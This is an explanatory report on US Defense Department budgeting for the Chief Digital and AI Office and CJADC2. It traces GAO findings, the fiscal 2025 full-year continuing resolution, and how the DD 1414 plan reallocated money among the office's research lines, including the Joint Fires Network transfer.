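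A team led by the Joint Staff and the CDAO has written a strategy, an implementation plan and several other guides. In October 2024 it finished a document listing 12 functions that CJADC2 systems should perform, such as tracking targets over time and sharing data with allies. Team officials said this gave everyone a common framework. GAO agreed that the goal was now clearer but found that none of the documents provided a way to direct investment toward it. Officials at several combatant commands could not explain how their projects contributed to the goal, and some, including those at Indo-Pacific Command, wanted to know which efforts to prioritize.

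The choice of which programs to count could change a budget total substantially. GAO's list of related efforts includes the Missile Defense Agency's command and control system, for which the R-1 shows a request of $569.7 million. If counted, that program alone would account for about 41 percent of the $1.4 billion. GAO described the system's contribution to CJADC2 as unclear, as it did for the services' programs.

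More money would not remove some of the obstacles GAO found. Classification rules keep data from allies, and a restriction can be hard to loosen once applied. Two allies that each share data with the United States cannot use the same network unless they also have an agreement with each other. The CDAO was using one contractor's AI software in its experiments, and officials worried about depending on it because switching later could be expensive.

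GAO recommended that the department create an investment framework, share the lessons of its experiments more widely, and identify and address the main obstacles. The department agreed with the second and third recommendations and partly agreed with the first. It said that an existing process, capability portfolio management, would mature to give the secretary of defense the information needed to oversee these investments. GAO accepted that this could largely meet the recommendation if the process had clear guidance and an accurate way to track progress. At the time of the review, the department had not fully implemented the process for CJADC2.

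The fiscal 2027 request is more specific than the fiscal 2025 slide because it gives an amount for two named CJADC2 systems. This makes part of the spending easier to follow, but the request still just lists purchases, and GAO had asked for a way to judge whether such purchases bring the department closer to its goals.

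## What Congress enacted under the full-year continuing resolution

Congress never passed a regular defense appropriations act for fiscal 2025. The House passed its version (H.R. 8774) in June 2024 by 217 votes to 198, and the Senate Appropriations Committee approved its own (S. 4921) unanimously that August. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2025 Department of Defense Appropriations* (2025), the Senate bill went no further. Three continuing resolutions funded the department instead:

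- P.L. 118-83, enacted on September 26, 2024, provided money through December 20.
- P.L. 118-158, enacted on December 21, extended that funding through March 14, 2025.
- P.L. 119-4, which President Donald Trump signed on March 15, covered the rest of the fiscal year.

The third continuing resolution, which covered the full year, passed the House by 217 to 213 and the Senate by 54 to 46. The Defense Department had not operated under a full-year continuing resolution since at least fiscal 1977, the first fiscal year to start in October.

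### The short resolutions and the CDAO's new lines

The two short resolutions covered 165 days, nearly half the fiscal year, and generally held the department to fiscal 2024 levels. Seamus Daniels, a budget analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, explained in DefenseScoop's *Congress sets Pentagon research, development, test and evaluation spending at $141B* (2025) that a typical continuing resolution "does not fund 'new start' programs." That was a problem for the CDAO because its JADC2 and Alpha-1 lines were new and had no fiscal 2024 amount to continue. Together they made up $276.3 million, or 42 percent, of the office's RDT&E request.

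The work may have been at less risk than the budget lines. The CDAO was already running its experiments and building the data layer, apparently with Dem/Val money, and moving an existing project to a new line does not make the project new. The office could probably have kept paying for that work from the Dem/Val line until March. Any new work in the two lines would have had to wait.

The delay did not shrink the year's funding, because the full-year amounts cover all twelve months. They include whatever agencies had already spent under the short resolutions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section-by-Section Summary of the Full-Year Continuing Appropriations Act, 2025* (2025). RDT&E money lasts two years, so the CDAO had until September 30, 2026, to commit it.

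### A continuing resolution with new amounts

U.S. Congress' *Full-Year Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2025* (2025), P.L. 119-4, repeats the fiscal 2024 amounts for most of the government, with exceptions. Its defense title works more like a regular appropriations act, setting a new fiscal 2025 amount for each of the main defense accounts, including all the RDT&E accounts. It also lets the Defense Department start new programs if the House-passed bill or the Senate committee's bill had included them.

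A regular defense appropriations act comes with an explanatory statement that lists an amount for every budget line, but P.L. 119-4 does not. Section 1422 instead gave the department 45 days to submit its own operating plan, after consulting the House and Senate defense subcommittees. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2025 Defense Appropriations* (2025), subcommittee leaders reportedly sent the department their own line-by-line tables in the week after enactment, as "the first step in consultation." The department submitted its plan, the DD 1414 *Base for Reprogramming Actions* (2025), on May 8, nine days after the deadline.

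This arrangement gave the department unusual freedom to divide up each account, though with limits. The plan could include only programs that appeared in one of the two bills or their committee reports. Once submitted, it became the baseline for measuring later changes. The law also allowed the department to transfer up to $8 billion between accounts, up from the $6 billion Congress had originally allowed for fiscal 2024.

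### The research total

The RDT&E accounts received $141.2 billion, less than either chamber's bill would have provided.

| Stage | RDT&E ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 enacted | 148.3 |
| Fiscal 2025 request | 143.2 |
| House-passed bill | 146.5 |
| Senate committee bill | 145.1 |
| Fiscal 2025 enacted | 141.2 |

The enacted amount was $2.0 billion below the request and $7.1 billion, or 4.8 percent, below fiscal 2024. It excludes $110.7 million for RDT&E in a separate disaster relief law.

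Congress did not cut Defense-wide RDT&E, the account that pays for all four of the CDAO's lines. It provided $35.24 billion, about $11 million more than the department had requested. The Army also received slightly more than it requested, so the overall reduction came from the Navy, Air Force and Space Force accounts combined.

The full-year law provided $1.6 billion less than the department requested for the accounts covered by the law's defense title. The Congressional Research Service gives the law's base amount as $831.3 billion, and the comparable part of the request was $832.9 billion. The full request of $849.8 billion also included military construction and family housing, which the defense title excludes, so comparing that figure with the law's base amount makes the cut look larger than $18 billion.

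### Why there is no enacted figure for AI

The law appropriates the $35.24 billion for defense-wide RDT&E as a single amount and sets nothing aside for AI as a whole. The DD 1414 divides the money among budget lines, but without program lists for the $1.8 billion AI request and the $1.4 billion CJADC2 request, nobody outside the department can tell which lines to add up for either. Neither the law nor the department's plan therefore supports a claim that Congress approved, raised or cut either figure.

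The account total does not show how individual lines changed, because large changes within an account can cancel out. For example, the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, requested nothing for its fielding line, but the DD 1414 lists $595 million for it. Some of that money may well go to AI, but the document does not specify the technology. The listed purposes include $220 million to support combatant commands and $240 million for projects the services had committed to fund.

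### The four CDAO lines after enactment

The DD 1414 gives a figure for individual budget lines and a short reason for each change to the request. A mark beside an entry shows that Congress identified the change in its post-enactment tables. A second mark identifies congressional additions that the department may not move during fiscal 2025 except for "proper execution," which in practice means moving the money to where the right office can spend it.

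Most of the unmarked entries are transfers. Their labels suggest that the department requested them, and a few name the Office of the Secretary of Defense as the requester, but the document does not identify who requested most of them. The table shows every change to the CDAO's lines.

| Budget line | Request ($ million) | Change ($ million) | Reason given | Marked as Congress's? | Base ($ million) |
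|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JADC2 | 222.9 | +79.3 | Joint Fires Network, from Rapid Prototyping | No | 301.3 |
| | | −0.9 | Transfer to Office of Strategic Capital | No | |
| | | +34.4 and −34.4 | "SWB" realignment within the line | No | |
| Dem/Val | 371.8 | +3.0 | Preparing defense data for large language models | Yes | 383.0 |
| | | +3.0 | Warfighter AI data access and analysis | Yes | |
| | | −6.9 | Prior-year underexecution | Yes | |
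| | | +12.0 | Transfer from CDAO Activities | No | |
| Alpha-1 | 53.3 | None | – | – | 53.3 |
| CDAO Activities | 9.3 | +12.0 | Secure document generation pilot | Yes | 9.3 |
| | | −12.0 | Transfer to Dem/Val | No | |
| Total | 657.3 | +89.5 | | | 746.9 |

The office's total rose by 13.6 percent, mostly because it includes the Joint Fires Network, which the department had requested on a different line. Without the network, the four lines come to $667.6 million, 1.6 percent above the request. Congress's tables added $18.0 million for three projects and cut $6.9 million because the office had been slow to use earlier money, for a net gain of $11.1 million.

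Congress more than doubled the CDAO Activities line by adding a $12 million pilot for generating secure documents. The department then moved the pilot to Dem/Val under the "proper execution" exception, so the CDAO Activities line appears unchanged between the first and last columns. The move increased the Dem/Val line by $11.1 million. Without the pilot, Dem/Val would have shrunk by about $0.9 million, because the cut for underexecution was larger than the two AI additions.

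The "SWB" entries also leave the total unchanged, but they may matter more. The DD 1414 does not expand the abbreviation in the JADC2 line, but it most likely stands for "southwest border." The comptroller used "SWB" for a Department of Defense *Reprogramming Action* that moved $447.2 million to support the Department of Homeland Security, including detention operations. The Army's section of the DD 1414 uses the same label for $1.05 billion moved from building maintenance to combat units.

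If that reading is right, the department redirected $34.4 million of the JADC2 line to a border mission. That would leave $187.6 million for the work originally requested, 16 percent less than the request, even though the line as a whole grew by 35 percent. The entries do not describe what the $34.4 million would buy, so it could still have paid for data and command software, used at the border instead of in the original projects.

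These bases are also weaker evidence of what Congress decided than line amounts in a normal year, because the statute fixes the account totals and makes the department's plan the baseline, and the subcommittees' tables came after the vote. The JADC2 line's fiscal 2025 base under P.L. 119-4 is $301.3 million, but saying Congress "enacted" that amount would wrongly imply that it voted on the line. The DD 1414's cover adds to the confusion by giving March 15, 2025, the day Trump signed the law, as the approval date.

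### Following the Joint Fires Network money

The network's $79.3 million was a transfer that increased one line without adding new money. The request had placed it in the Rapid Prototyping Program, line 103 of the R-1, which totaled $152.1 million. Congress's tables cut $3.4 million from that line to "maintain level of effort," and the transfer removed another $79.3 million, leaving a base of $69.5 million.

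The DD 1414 then adds the same $79.3 million to line 155, the JADC2 line, which alone would raise it from $222.9 million to $302.2 million. The final figure is $301.3 million because $0.9 million went to the Office of Strategic Capital, which supports defense investment in industry.

The department calls this a "functional transfer." The likely reason for the transfer is that the JADC2 line was already paying for the network's data layer. Neither entry has the mark for Congress's tables, so the move was probably the department's idea. The transfer added nothing to the department's total. It would change the CJADC2 total only if the $1.4 billion had previously excluded the network, and the public documents do not show whether it did.

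### What the committees had proposed

In its report on the Senate bill, the Senate committee recommended $36.9 billion for defense-wide RDT&E, which was more than the final law provided and $1.7 billion above the request. About $1.2 billion of that was emergency money, exempt from the spending caps. The committee recommended no money for the CDAO's intelligence line, as the department had proposed.

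The committee also cut the Rapid Prototyping Program by $61.3 million, to $90.9 million. The cut is smaller than the $79.3 million later moved out for the Joint Fires Network, so the committee cannot have made only that transfer. It would have had to leave some of the network's money in the program or add money for something else.

The House and Senate marks for the four active CDAO lines are in the tables of the two committee reports, H.Rept. 118-557 and S.Rept. 118-204. They show what each committee wanted but cannot be used as the final amounts. On some lines, the final plan matches the Senate committee's mark. For example, both cut the $53.1 million request on one line for the Rapid Defense Experimentation Reserve to $23.8 million. On others, they moved in opposite directions. The committee added $8.0 million to a $53.7 million line for operational energy, while the final plan cut that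 line by $3.9 million.

The reports also had little legal force over these amounts. The Congressional Research Service notes that they do not apply to the full-year law unless the law says so. The law did use the bills and reports to determine which programs could go into the plan, but inclusion did not guarantee a program the amount either committee had recommended.

### Later changes to the lines

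A base is the starting point for the year's spending plan, and money can move afterward. For RDT&E, the DD 1414 limits reprogrammings made without Congress's prior approval to $15 million or 20 percent of a line, whichever is less. That limit is $15 million for the JADC2 and Dem/Val lines, about $10.7 million for Alpha-1 and $1.9 million for CDAO Activities.

Readers can check the bases against the fiscal 2025 column of the fiscal 2026 R-1. If that column differs from the DD 1414, the first thing to look for is a transfer included in only one of the documents, especially the $79.3 million transfer. Actual amounts for fiscal 2025 should appear in the fiscal 2027 R-1, since each R-1 reports actuals from two years earlier.

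For fiscal 2026, Congress returned to a regular defense appropriations act. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2026* is the explanatory statement for that act, and it gives the language in that year's House and Senate committee reports the same weight as its own unless otherwise stated. Readers can therefore start there to find Congress's fiscal 2026 decisions on the CDAO's budget lines, rather than infer them from a plan the department wrote.

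Comparing the JADC2 line across those years requires some care because responsibility for the Joint Fires Network moved again. On October 1, 2025, the first day of fiscal 2026, an Air Force office for command, control and communications set up a program office to lead the network, according to Blumenstein's *C3BM takes lead on Joint Fires Network*. Breaking Defense's *Joint Fires Network will complete transition from R&D to acquisition program* (2025) described this as the last step in turning the network from an experiment into a formal acquisition program.

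Changing the lead office does not automatically move the budget line, but the network's funding may well have moved to the new office. If so, a drop of around $79 million in the JADC2 line after fiscal 2025 would reflect only that transfer. The fiscal 2027 request combines the network and the Maven Smart System in a single $2.3 billion figure, which cannot be compared directly with the $79.3 million or with the CDAO's JADC2 line.
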